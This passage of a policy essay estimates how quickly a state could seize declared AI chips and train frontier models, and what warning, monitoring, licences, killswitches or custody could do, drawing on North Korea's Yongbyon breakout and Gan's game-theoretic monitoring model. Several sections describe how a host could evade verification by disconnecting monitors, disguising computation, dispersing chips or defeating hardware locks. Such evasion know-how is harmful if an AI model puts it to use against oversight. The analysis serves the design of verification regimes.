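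Enrichment centrifuges are a closer comparison than either. Both centrifuges and chips have a measurable capacity, given in separative work per year for centrifuges and operations per second for chips. The breakout time is the work required divided by the total capacity available, and the machines can be used again afterwards.

The host state could probably disconnect the monitoring equipment quickly. Cameras and power meters only record activity, so staff could unplug them or leave them running with nobody receiving the data. Monitoring built into the chips is harder to remove, but Scher and colleagues doubt that the security features of 2025 chips would withstand a determined state. If other governments could switch the chips off remotely, they might be able to stop the host state from using them.

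Setting up the network could take longer. To train models, the host would have to install fast cables and switches and get them working together, because thousands of chips adjust one shared set of weights and must constantly exchange their results. Inference could run on slower connections, since a small group of chips can answer a request alone.

There is no good estimate of how long rewiring a site would take, but construction times suggest an upper limit. Finke gives four months for the fastest frontier data centre so far, and that covered the whole facility. A host state would already have the building, power supply, cooling and chips, so it could presumably rewire the site in less time if it had the parts. It could buy the parts beforehand. The MIRI draft's register covers only network equipment attached to declared chips, so an agreement that relied on slow cables would also need to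 track stocks of fast ones.

Limits on power are easier to undo. If inspectors had made the operator switch chips off, the host could switch them on again unless the inspectors had also removed electrical equipment. Restrictions on chip speed or number formats might be just as easy to reverse if they were only software settings.

A government that planned the seizure could have staff, software and data ready in advance, but one that acted on impulse might wait months for them.

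### How chips differ from spent fuel

The table compares the fuel North Korea seized with chips in a declared data centre.

| | Spent fuel at Yongbyon | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Processing before use | Chemical separation by remote control | None, but the network may need rewiring |
| Moving | About 8,000 radioactive rods containing 50 tonnes of uranium | Ordinary freight, in small lots if necessary |
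| What it takes to use them | A reprocessing plant | Steady power, cooling and fast connections among thousands of chips |
| Failures | Plutonium lost to the waste is hard to recover | A failed run costs time but leaves the chips intact |
| Ageing | The rods become less dangerous to handle | Chips typically last a few years |
| After the first use | A nuclear explosion destroys the bomb's plutonium as usable material | The same chips can start another run |

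Chips are easy to move in small numbers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025, despite American export controls. A government could move chips within its own borders much more easily than the smugglers could bring them into China.

But scattered chips are poorly suited to training. If the host split its 100,000 chips evenly among a hundred sites without fast links between them, a training run that took two months on the full cluster would take more than 16 years at any one site. The scattered chips could still run existing models. The host would therefore have to choose between keeping the chips together to train quickly and dispersing them to make them harder to find.

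The chips' power needs also make them harder to hide. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. The essay *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that a state running 10,000 advanced chips inside a mountain on diesel generators would need about one tanker of fuel a day. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need ten tankers a day, or about 580 over a 58-day run. Doing the same run with 10,000 chips would take 580 days and just as many tankers, but the state could spread the deliveries out to one a day. A secret site connected to a power station would avoid the tankers but need a large transmission line.

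Chip failures would do little to stop a first run. If, pessimistically, a quarter of the chips failed each year and the host could not buy replacements, it would lose between 4% and 5% of them in 58 days, which would lengthen the run by a day or two. Failures also interrupt the work, but operators save the weights regularly and restart from the last copy. The host could take spare parts from broken chips or hold some working ones in reserve.

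The losses would matter more over several years. At the same failure rate, 42% of the chips would be left after three years. But more efficient methods could more than make up for this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the surviving chips could do as much after three years as eleven times the original stock could at the start. This is partly why the MIRI draft bans research into such methods.

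A state could also reuse the chips after a failed training run, correcting the error and starting again. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre of that time could train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than twenty times a month. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. After a successful run, the host could copy the finished model and use the same chips to run it.

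### How long the training run would take

The length of a training run in seconds is

F ÷ (N × S)

where F is the total FLOP, N is the number of chips and S is the useful operations each chip performs per second. Scher and colleagues take an H100's top speed in an 8-bit number format, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assume that training achieves half of it. S is then about 10¹⁵.

xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run listed in the summary of findings by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The table shows how long runs of both sizes would take, as well as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. The last row corresponds roughly to the size of the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic,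 one of the world's largest data centres.

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 990 years | 1,980 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months | 38 months |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 58 days | 116 days |
| 700,000 | 24 minutes | 8 days | 17 days |

The state with 100,000 chips could break the draft's training limit within three hours of getting its network running. It could match Grok 4's training run in about two months, compared with the five and a half months North Korea said it spent separating its plutonium.

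These times are optimistic for the host because they assume a smooth run at high efficiency. Under the earlier assumptions for an ordinary well-run job, which were the more common 16-bit format and 40% of top speed, the 58-day run would take 145 days. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed only 15% to 35% of top speed for the main training stages of two Chinese companies, whose H800 chips have slower connections than H100s. At those speeds, the run would take five and a half to 13 months. A host with a hastily rebuilt network might be no faster.

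Training a model like Grok 4 on sixteen chips would take 990 years, which is too long for any government. With 10,000 chips it would take 19 months, and even that is unattractive because better hardware and methods may appear in the meantime. Epoch AI considers this when estimating the longest training run worth doing.

### Experiments, people and existing models

A final training run is only the last stage of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimated that the final runs of released models accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024, when it spent some $5 billion. They put the shares at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, both much smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the three companies' spending went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research.

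If a host state needed experiments in the same proportion, its 58 days would become eight to twenty months. That probably overestimates the time needed for a single model, since the spending covered everything the companies were working on. A state copying known methods could also skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs and found them at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. They considered the evidence inconclusive because it covered only three companies.

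More computing does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was trained in its first stage on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that it lacked other companies' improvements in method. A host that seized chips without knowing the best methods might spend two months training a disappointing model, while a host with better methods might need far less time. For example, if improved methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, then after two years a host that knew them could match Grok 4's capability with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 100,000 chips could perform in under a week.

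A host state would need only a fairly small team to use seized chips, but qualified people are hard to find. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. DeepSeek listed 199 authors on its V3 paper, and Google listed 1,135 contributors to Gemini 1.5. David Luan, who ran an Amazon research lab, estimated that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a very large computing budget. The United States and China have such people, but a smaller country that hosted chips in return for joining an agreement might not. A long ban on AI research would also scatter the teams and leave their knowledge out of date.

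Data is easier to prepare, because a state can collect and store it in advance without using any AI chips. Producing synthetic data takes computing power, though, so the host might have to seize the chips first.

A host state would save the most time by starting from a model it already has. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall those copies. A state could train one further, much as Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% would save it most of the work of enrichment. The MIRI draft therefore sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. With 100,000 seized chips, a state would pass that limit in 17 minutes.

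The host could also run existing models instead of training new ones. Running many copies of a model needs no fast network across the site, so it could begin within hours. The danger would depend on how capable AI had become before the agreement froze it. Scher and colleagues want to freeze AI capabilities before any model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, because inspectors would otherwise have to police every use of the chips, not just training.

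### How far a large run is from a dangerous system

The IAEA can plan around 8 kg of plutonium per bomb, but AI has no comparable figure. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so they set their limits low. Developers had already exceeded one of these limits, 10²⁴ FLOP, many times by 2025. A host that passed it in three hours would have violated the agreement but would not necessarily be meaningfully closer to superintelligence.

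The largest disagreement is over how much AI can speed up its own development. If AI can do most of the research, a host might go from a model like today's to a far more capable one in months, using chips it already has. If people still have to choose the experiments and wait for results, the same step could take years.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what the faster view implies. The pace of AI progress in the model is research productivity, which rises as AI improves, multiplied by the square root of the computing power devoted to research. Doubling the chips therefore raises the pace by about 41%. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end, research runs ten times as fast as at the start with the same computing power.

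At full speed the whole period takes 18 months, but the first half of the progress takes about 15 of them and the second half only three. A state that seized its chips near the beginning would still need more than a year, while one that seized them halfway through the progress might need only three months. On this view, the level at which an agreement freezes AI affects breakout time more than a moderate change in the number of chips does.

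A growing stock of chips has a similar effect in Gan's model. A country six months behind a leader that has paused needs 12 months to catch up if it breaks the agreement at the start, but under six if it waits two years. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report slower growth, with the capacity added each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the catch-up time would shrink more slowly. Governments could slow it further by limiting chip production, which the MIRI draft would allow.

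The 18 months is an assumption in Gan's model, based on a judgement by the AI Futures Project. Gan also tests a version that takes 36 months. The evidence for choosing between them is indirect. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited forecasts by independent experts whose median dates for AI automating AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Scher and colleagues also thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up work towards superintelligence by much.

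Models have improved greatly since then. Bogaart and colleagues report that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, scoring higher than the earlier trend predicted. In another test, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used software patches to work out how to break into six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra in the paper and to write the simulation code.

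These results show that AI can do skilled technical work, and a host state could run a model like GLM 5.3 on its seized chips without anyone's permission. A program can check at once whether an attack on a browser works, but deciding which training method will succeed at large scale usually requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that developers need such experiments before they commit to a long training run, Transformer reports. AI models doing research for the host would need the same chips as the experiments, so their speed would not remove the delay entirely.

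### The objection that breakout would be too fast

These times support an objection that Scher and colleagues raise against their own plan, which is that a country might use existing chips to break out before anyone could stop it. By contrast, they estimate that rebuilding after full decommissioning could take a decade or more. The essay on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website gives a similar figure for copying the supply chain, even for a technologically advanced country, but the two estimates are not independent because the same MIRI team helped with the essay.

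The delay is long mainly because a few companies dominate the industry. Most advanced AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories use. A state starting from nothing would have to reproduce decades of work by these firms and their suppliers. The delay would be shorter than a decade if new methods needed fewer or simpler chips.

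Scher and colleagues reply that they expect strong verification to be enough if governments also have the political will to enforce the rules. They accept that they may not have found the best balance between safety and the use of existing AI. They are confident only in an agreement that starts soon, because later methods might need much less computing power.

The reply is most convincing for a small state with few chips and powerful opponents, and weaker for the United States and China. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Both countries also have the most experienced developers, and under the MIRI draft each could veto official action against itself.

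Governments could also limit how many chips a host state has, rather than letting it keep them all or destroying the industry. Negotiators with Iran wanted a year's warning, and they set limits on its centrifuges and uranium to provide it. Under the same approach, and on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, a host could have about 16,000 H100-equivalents if a training run the size of Grok 4's had to take at least a year. That is a little over 2% of the computing power at New Carlisle. If training methods became three times as efficient in a year, the limit would have to fall to about 5,300 to keep the same delay. The limit would have to cover all the chips a state could connect, because otherwise the state could seize several sites that were each under the limit and pool their chips.

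## How much warning other states would have

On favourable assumptions, a host state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could match Grok 4's training run about two months after getting its network running. Other governments could respond in that time only if they knew about the seizure. They might learn of it from political signals beforehand, from the alarm when monitoring stops, or from watching the site afterwards. The table compares what they learned in North Korea's case with what they might learn about a data centre.

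| Kind of warning | North Korea, 2002 to 2003 | A seized data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Political signals beforehand | 10 days from the letter ending the freeze, or 38 from the oil suspension | Perhaps unusual hiring, purchases or quarrels with inspectors; perhaps nothing |
| Alarm when monitoring stops | Same day, from inspectors on site | Same day or sooner, but a lost signal could be a fault |
| Knowledge afterwards | The reactor was visibly running; reprocessing was still in doubt seven months later | The site would be visibly running; its computations would be mostly hidden |

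### Signals before a seizure

A government planning a seizure could collect training data, recruit researchers and buy fast network switches while inspectors were still on site. Outsiders might notice some of this. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests comparing customs records with what declared facilities need, and having banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. The same checks could cover switches and cables. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found in *How to Catch a GPU* that some proposals would also track where AI researchers work.

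Each of these preparations has an innocent explanation, since companies that only run existing models also hire people and replace equipment. Political statements can be ambiguous too. When North Korea said in November 2002 that the Agreed Framework was hanging by a thread, it could have been threatening to leave or complaining about the oil. Iraq gave no signal in 1990, and the IAEA learned of its plan five years later. Early signals are probably too weak to justify action against a host, but they would give governments a reason to agree on a response in advance.

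### Telling an expulsion from a fault or a dispute

If inspectors work at the site, they can report their own expulsion. A loss of remote monitoring data is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a cut cable, a power failure, a software error or a seizure. No agreement to monitor AI chips exists, so there is no record of how long it takes to tell these causes apart.

The simplest way for other states to check whether a fault is real is to ask the host to admit technicians. A host with a real fault has every reason to agree, so a few days should usually be enough to find out. If the check took a week, a host that was seizing the chips would gain about an eighth of the 58 days it needed to match Grok 4's training run. Other states could tolerate that delay if they acted promptly afterwards.

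A dispute over access could last much longer. Iran began restricting inspectors in February 2021 and was still in the NPT in December 2026. A host could similarly accuse inspectors of spying, or admit them to some halls but not others. Two months of argument would be long enough to complete the whole training run.

Some of these complaints would be genuine. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that the records needed to check a data centre can also reveal how a company trains its models or how quickly a state could mobilise its chips. A host that fears this will want to share less, which leaves other states less certain that it is complying.

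Daley compares the problem with the test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Governments would face a similar political choice about how much doubt to accept when a data centre stopped reporting. Daley recommends a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, with the consequences of a breach agreed in advance.

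The MIRI draft requires operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and this rule could also help. If it applied whenever monitoring was lost, for any reason, other governments would only need to find out whether the site was still running, which they can often do from outside, instead of working out the host's motives.

### What outsiders could see afterwards

Other governments would start with better information than they had about Yongbyon. They would know from the register how many chips there were and where, so they could calculate the most training the host could have done. On the earlier assumptions about speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, roughly half of Grok 4's training total. The host would probably have done less, but outsiders could not easily tell how much less.

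Satellite images would help only a little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that ordinary images are better for tracking construction than for tracking work at a finished site. In April 2025, for example, a developer in the United Arab Emirates announced that a data centre's steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. Once a site is working, the main visible activity may be vehicle traffic, which shows only that staff are there.

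Analysts can estimate a site's power capacity from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes counting the cooling units and measuring their fans to calculate how much heat the equipment could remove. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. But an ordinary satellite image does not show how fast the fans are turning, so a busy site can look the same as an idle one.

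Heat is a better sign of activity. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out when a data centre has started operating, though a hostile host state could keep drones out of its airspace. Satellites can take images without the host's permission, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks that HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, could probably detect heat from features of this kind.

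Electricity use would show roughly how much computing the site was doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests converting a site's energy consumption into an approximate number of FLOP. Without the host's cooperation, other states might need spies to get grid data on the site's electricity use.

None of these methods shows what the chips are computing. A data centre gives off heat whether it is training a new model or answering questions with an existing one, and this one would already have been running existing models before the seizure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that a chip's work would be difficult to identify from its power use if a capable state were trying to disguise it. Access to the code would make this easier, but the host would have just ended that access. *Verification for International AI Governance*,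 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, likewise concludes that states can learn on their own roughly what computing and power infrastructure other states have, but cannot reliably learn what the computers are doing.

Nor does training release anything comparable to the krypton-85 that American analysts looked for in 2003.

### If the host moves the chips

Outsiders would know even less if the host moved its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has tried to hide them. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A state that tried to conceal its sites could hide even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

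Electricity records alone would not be enough to identify a site running AI chips, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

Sales records can show who bought the chips, but not necessarily where they are now. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Owners may also move chips after an inspection. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report that smugglers had installed chips in data centres outside China, waited until they passed inspection, then dismantled and shipped them to China. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of such sites, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands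 of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

Intelligence agencies can sometimes give more warning. In February 2026 a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on banned Nvidia chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official would not say how the government knew. By then the training was over, and DeepSeek was expected to release the model within days. The United States may have known earlier, but the public evidence does not show that it could have given a warning in time.

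Someone who works at the site could reveal what the chips are being used to train. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that interviews and whistleblower programmes will work well. But once expelled, inspectors could no longer interview staff, and the host could cut off employees' contact with the outside, so other governments would need sources in place beforehand. Daley argues that news of a forbidden training run is "information, not a warning" if it arrives after the host has finished and copied the model.

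### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

Gan models how much time a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke an agreement to pause AI development. In the scenario, the leader and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their models but keep adding chips. The follower then secretly resumes work while the leader remains paused.

The follower advances by doing its own research and adopting the leader's methods. At first, those methods account for 81% of the follower's progress. They help less as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

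Gan's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The restart time is zero in the main example. The window starts when the cheating starts, so any delay in discovering the cheating leaves less time to respond.

The window shrinks because the follower keeps adding chips, enough in Gan's example to double its research capacity every year. The models stay frozen, so the visible gap between the countries does not change, but a follower that cheats later has more chips to close it with. After 24 months of compliance, it needs only 5.74 months to close the gap.

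Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter the follower. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If the leader discovers the breakout in time, the leader restarts and both countries race. Cheating risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7. It stops being attractive once the chance of discovery reaches about 32%.

That chance depends on how intensively inspectors look and how long they have. If they would expose a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they do so within a window of w months is

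1 − e^(−mw)

To reach 32%, m × w must be about 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more intensive monitoring, and each country pays for its share. Gan sets the cost so that neither country would pay for a rate above 0.0556 a month, because at any higher rate cooperating would be worth less than racing. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring rate needed per month | Would both countries pay? |
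|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, in this example, the countries would have no reason to keep paying for enough monitoring.

In this model, the minimum monitoring rate deters a follower from cheating even though cheating would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would require a monitoring rate of about 0.19 a month, which is six times the minimum and more than three times the highest rate either country would accept.

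### How much depends on the inputs

Gan chose the values of cooperation, breakout, racing and the cost of monitoring for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement supportable until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme moves the end of the agreement from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan also fixes the leader's opportunity to cheat at 12 months and assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, which leaves out the problem of telling a seizure from a fault. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though in Gan's simulation the leader could restart later and still reach the most advanced AI first.

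The result is especially sensitive to how many chips the follower has. At the start of the pause, a follower that has as much computing power as the leader, but is six months behind and relies only on its own research, would need 4.4 months to catch up. At the baseline monitoring cost, no agreement between such countries could be sustained.

In Gan's main example, the follower does its own research only as fast as it could with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. China has about 14% as much AI computing power as the United States, based on the shares Bogaart and colleagues report. If computing power were the only difference, Gan's results for better-equipped followers suggest that China would catch up in 7.6 to 9.1 months. The agreement would then stop being supportable within eight months.

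### How an open seizure differs

When a host expels inspectors, other states learn of the breakout almost at once, so extra monitoring would not give them more time to respond. In Gan's example, the host would lose by breaking out openly, because the leader would respond immediately and the host's payoff would fall from 2.5 under cooperation to 1.0 in a race. A government would break out openly only if it valued the outcomes differently or expected other states to hesitate.

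North Korea had good reason to expect other states to hesitate. The six-party talks opened 248 days after it cut the seals at the pond. In Gan's example, a response that slow would come in time at the start of the pause, when the window is a year, but more than two months too late after two years of compliance, when the window is about 175 days.

The host in an open seizure might also advance faster than a secret cheater. Gan's follower cheats with its normal research programme, but a real secret cheater would have to hide the work from inspectors and might have to use fewer chips. A host that had expelled the inspectors could use every chip it held.

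### Choosing limits by breakout time

A September 2026 proposal for an AI agreement would limit models and chips based on how much warning governments need. It borrows this approach from the 2015 Iran deal, which aimed for a year's warning. Under the AI limits, a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, defined as AI that can improve itself without human help or help people carry out biological attacks.

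The proposal's target is longer than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict. A better AI model can help build its successor, whereas having half the enriched uranium for a bomb does not help a state enrich the rest. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous system might therefore take less time than the fifth before it. The longer target is meant to give confidence of at least one real year of warning, because institutions react slowly and many hold their top-level meetings only once a year. States would still have time to respond if an estimated three years turned out to be one, but they might not if an estimated one year turned out to be four months.

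Governments could reach the target breakout time with different combinations of limits on models and chips. The author suggests that allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might leave about the same breakout time as allowing the weaker Claude Fable 5.0 with twice as many. If someone published a more efficient training method, governments would lower the limits again.

Meeting the target would probably require giving up models that already exist. The author thought in September that AI capable of fully improving itself was one to two years away, and that openly available models were six to eight months behind the best private ones. If governments destroyed the weights of every model better than the open ones, developers would be about 18 to 32 months from such AI at the current pace. Only the upper part of that range meets the two-year minimum, so governments would probably have to limit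 chips as well.

### Why nobody can yet measure the interval

Negotiators could calculate Iran's breakout time because they knew how much uranium a bomb needs, how much work it takes to enrich that uranium, and roughly how much work each centrifuge does. Most of the equivalent figures for AI are unknown, including how much training would produce a dangerous system.

The effect of AI on its own development is even less certain. Gan cites forecasts of how long it would take to go from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Their median estimates range from 9 to 18 months, but their 90th-percentile estimates range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A target of two to three years falls well within that uncertainty.

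It is also unclear how far chip limits would help. Suppose governments estimated a breakout time of one year and wanted three. If the host's main task were a single training run of known size, they could triple that time by cutting the host's chips to a third. If the main task were research, and research slowed as it does in Gan's model, they would have to cut its chips to a ninth. A host with 90,000 chips could keep 30,000 in the first case but only 10,000 in the second.

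Governments could use the lower figure to be safe, and inspectors could at least count the chips. But the host would give up another 20,000 chips because of a disputed forecast, and might have to give up more whenever the forecast changed. Unlike Iran, which could check the arithmetic behind its limits, an AI host would have to accept a judgement that its own experts might reasonably reject.

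## What other states could do: cut-offs, remote disabling, removal and force

Other governments might have to stop the chips within about 58 days to keep a host with 100,000 H100-equivalents from matching Grok 4's training run. They could use some measures at any time, but others would work only if the agreement had put them in place before the seizure.

| Measure | How soon it would affect the chips | Available in 2026? | Equivalent against North Korea |
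|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Months to years | Yes | UN sanctions, after nearly four years |
| Ending supplies of chips and parts | Years, as the chips wear out | Yes | Oil cut-offs; North Korea made its own reactor fuel |
| Licences that lapse | Within one licence period | Proposed only | None |
| Mutual shut-off devices | At once, if they still work | Proposed only | None |
| Custody in a third country | At once, if the custodian cooperates | Possible, but no AI agreement requires it | None; the fuel stayed at Yongbyon |
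| Cyber operations | Quickly with existing access, otherwise unpredictable | Yes | Useless against fuel rods in a pond |
| Air strikes | Hours to days after a decision | Yes | Washington had plans but did not use them |

### Sanctions and supply cut-offs

Governments can impose sanctions without prior arrangement, and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would speed up the first steps. Under its Article XI, an accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then call for sanctions, demand more monitoring or order the state to give up hardware. In North Korea's case, the IAEA's Board took 52 days just to refer the matter to the Security Council.

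But a penalty can be slow to work even when the finding is quick. The harshest sanctions on North Korea had been in force for more than a year before it offered to dismantle plants at Yongbyon, while a host with enough chips needs two months.

Suppliers could also stop selling the host new chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, call the threat to end export licences Washington's strongest tool for enforcing such deals, because AI chips last only three to five years. But if the host's chips were evenly spread in age, only 3% to 5% would wear out during a 58-day run. The threat would therefore matter much less to a government that wants a single powerful model than to one that wants a lasting AI industry.

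A cut-off would be fairly easy to organise, because TSMC dominates the production of advanced processors and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Suppliers could also withhold spare parts and software updates, but the host could stockpile parts in advance and keep using its existing software. Scher and colleagues point out that owners can decline to update their chips' firmware, the basic software built into them, so suppliers could not count on restricting the chips through an update.

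China is less exposed to a cut-off than most countries because it makes some of its own chips. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* cites public reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made about 200,000 of Huawei's AI chips in 2024 and was on course for about 400,000 in 2025. The chips were slower than Nvidia's best, and there were probably too few even for Chinese demand. A cut-off would slow China's AI work over several years but not stop it.

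### Licences that lapse

Chips could also be built to run only under a licence that other governments had to renew regularly. If the host expelled the inspectors, those governments would stop renewing the licence, and the chips would shut down when it ran out. Scher and colleagues mention such a scheme but leave it out of their draft.

The length of the licence determines how much computing the host could do after a seizure. The table assumes that the host seizes 100,000 H100-equivalents just after a renewal and immediately starts training at the speed used in the 58-day estimate.

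| Licence period | Most the host could compute | Share of Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.2% |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2% |
| 1 week | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 12% |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 52% |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 156% |

A weekly licence would stop this host well before it could train a model like Grok 4, but a quarterly one would expire too late to prevent it. Larger hosts would need shorter licences, since 700,000 chips could do seven times as much computation in the same time.

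The main advantage of a licence is that it works when other governments cannot agree. After North Korea cut the seals, every month without a decision gave it more time. With a licence, the chips would stop unless governments agreed to keep them running. If renewal needed both American and Chinese approval, neither country could use a veto to keep its own chips on. The MIRI draft is weaker here. Its Article VII allows remote deactivation of chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, but the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, would have to order it.

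A host could try to defeat the lock, since it would have the chips and could assign skilled engineers to the task. The security features of 2025 chips would probably not withstand such an attack. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose licences that work offline, but they say that mechanisms needing hardware changes are not ready for use.

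Another problem is that the scheme covers only new chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of uncontrolled chips, not their share of the total, which will fall as production grows. A state with 100,000 old chips could still carry out the 58-day run. Governments would have to retire the old chips or guard them more closely until they wore out.

Other governments could also abuse the licences. During a trade dispute, one might refuse to renew a rival's licences, shutting down its hospitals and banks along with its AI companies. Short licences increase the risk of accidental shutdowns too. A three-hour licence would keep the host close to the MIRI draft's training limit, but if the renewal system failed for half a day, every AI service that depended on those chips would stop.

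### Mutual shut-off devices

Scher and colleagues also suggest that American and Chinese officials could install "mutual killswitches" in each other's chip clusters, allowing either government to permanently disable the other's chips. Unlike a licence, a killswitch would act only if someone decided to use it, so a fault in the renewal system could not cause a shutdown.

The device would have to keep working through the seizure. The host would know roughly where it was and could try to remove or isolate it before expelling the inspectors. If the host succeeded, the device would only reveal the tampering, as a seal does. To do more than that, it would have to act before the host could disable it, which makes a mistaken shutdown more likely.

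Permanently disabling 100,000 H100s by mistake would destroy about $3 billion of equipment at 2025 prices. Hackers who gained control of the remote-disabling system could do the same damage, or a government might use it at the start of a war. Designers could require several officials to approve a shutdown, but this would slow the response. They could also make the shutdown reversible, but the host would then have chips it could try to repair.

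The United States would also lose far more than China if each disabled the other's chips, because it has about seven times as much AI computing power. It might therefore hesitate to use the device, and would have more reason to refuse it in the first place.

Finke hopes governments will build schemes in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and treats this as the more favourable case, but plans as if such schemes will not exist.

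### Keeping the chips in a third country

A government could also use chips located abroad, and its companies would send work to them over a network. If the government broke the agreement, the country holding the chips could cut the connection within minutes, then confiscate or destroy the chips. Scher and colleagues list this as another option their draft does not adopt.

Moving the material or chips to another country would remove the weakness that North Korea exploited. If the 8,000 fuel rods had been abroad in December 2002, North Korea could not have obtained plutonium from them by cutting the seals at Yongbyon. Iran took a similar step when it shipped low-enriched uranium to Russia. For chips, the main difficulty would be providing a new building and power supply abroad.

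However, the custodian could seize the chips for itself. It could also give in to threats or bribes from the government it was supposed to restrain, or that government could invade. Spreading the chips among several custodians would limit the loss if any one of them failed. Even so, the United States and China seem unlikely to move most of their AI capacity abroad, since their armed forces and intelligence services increasingly depend on it.

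### The American-backed data centres in the Gulf

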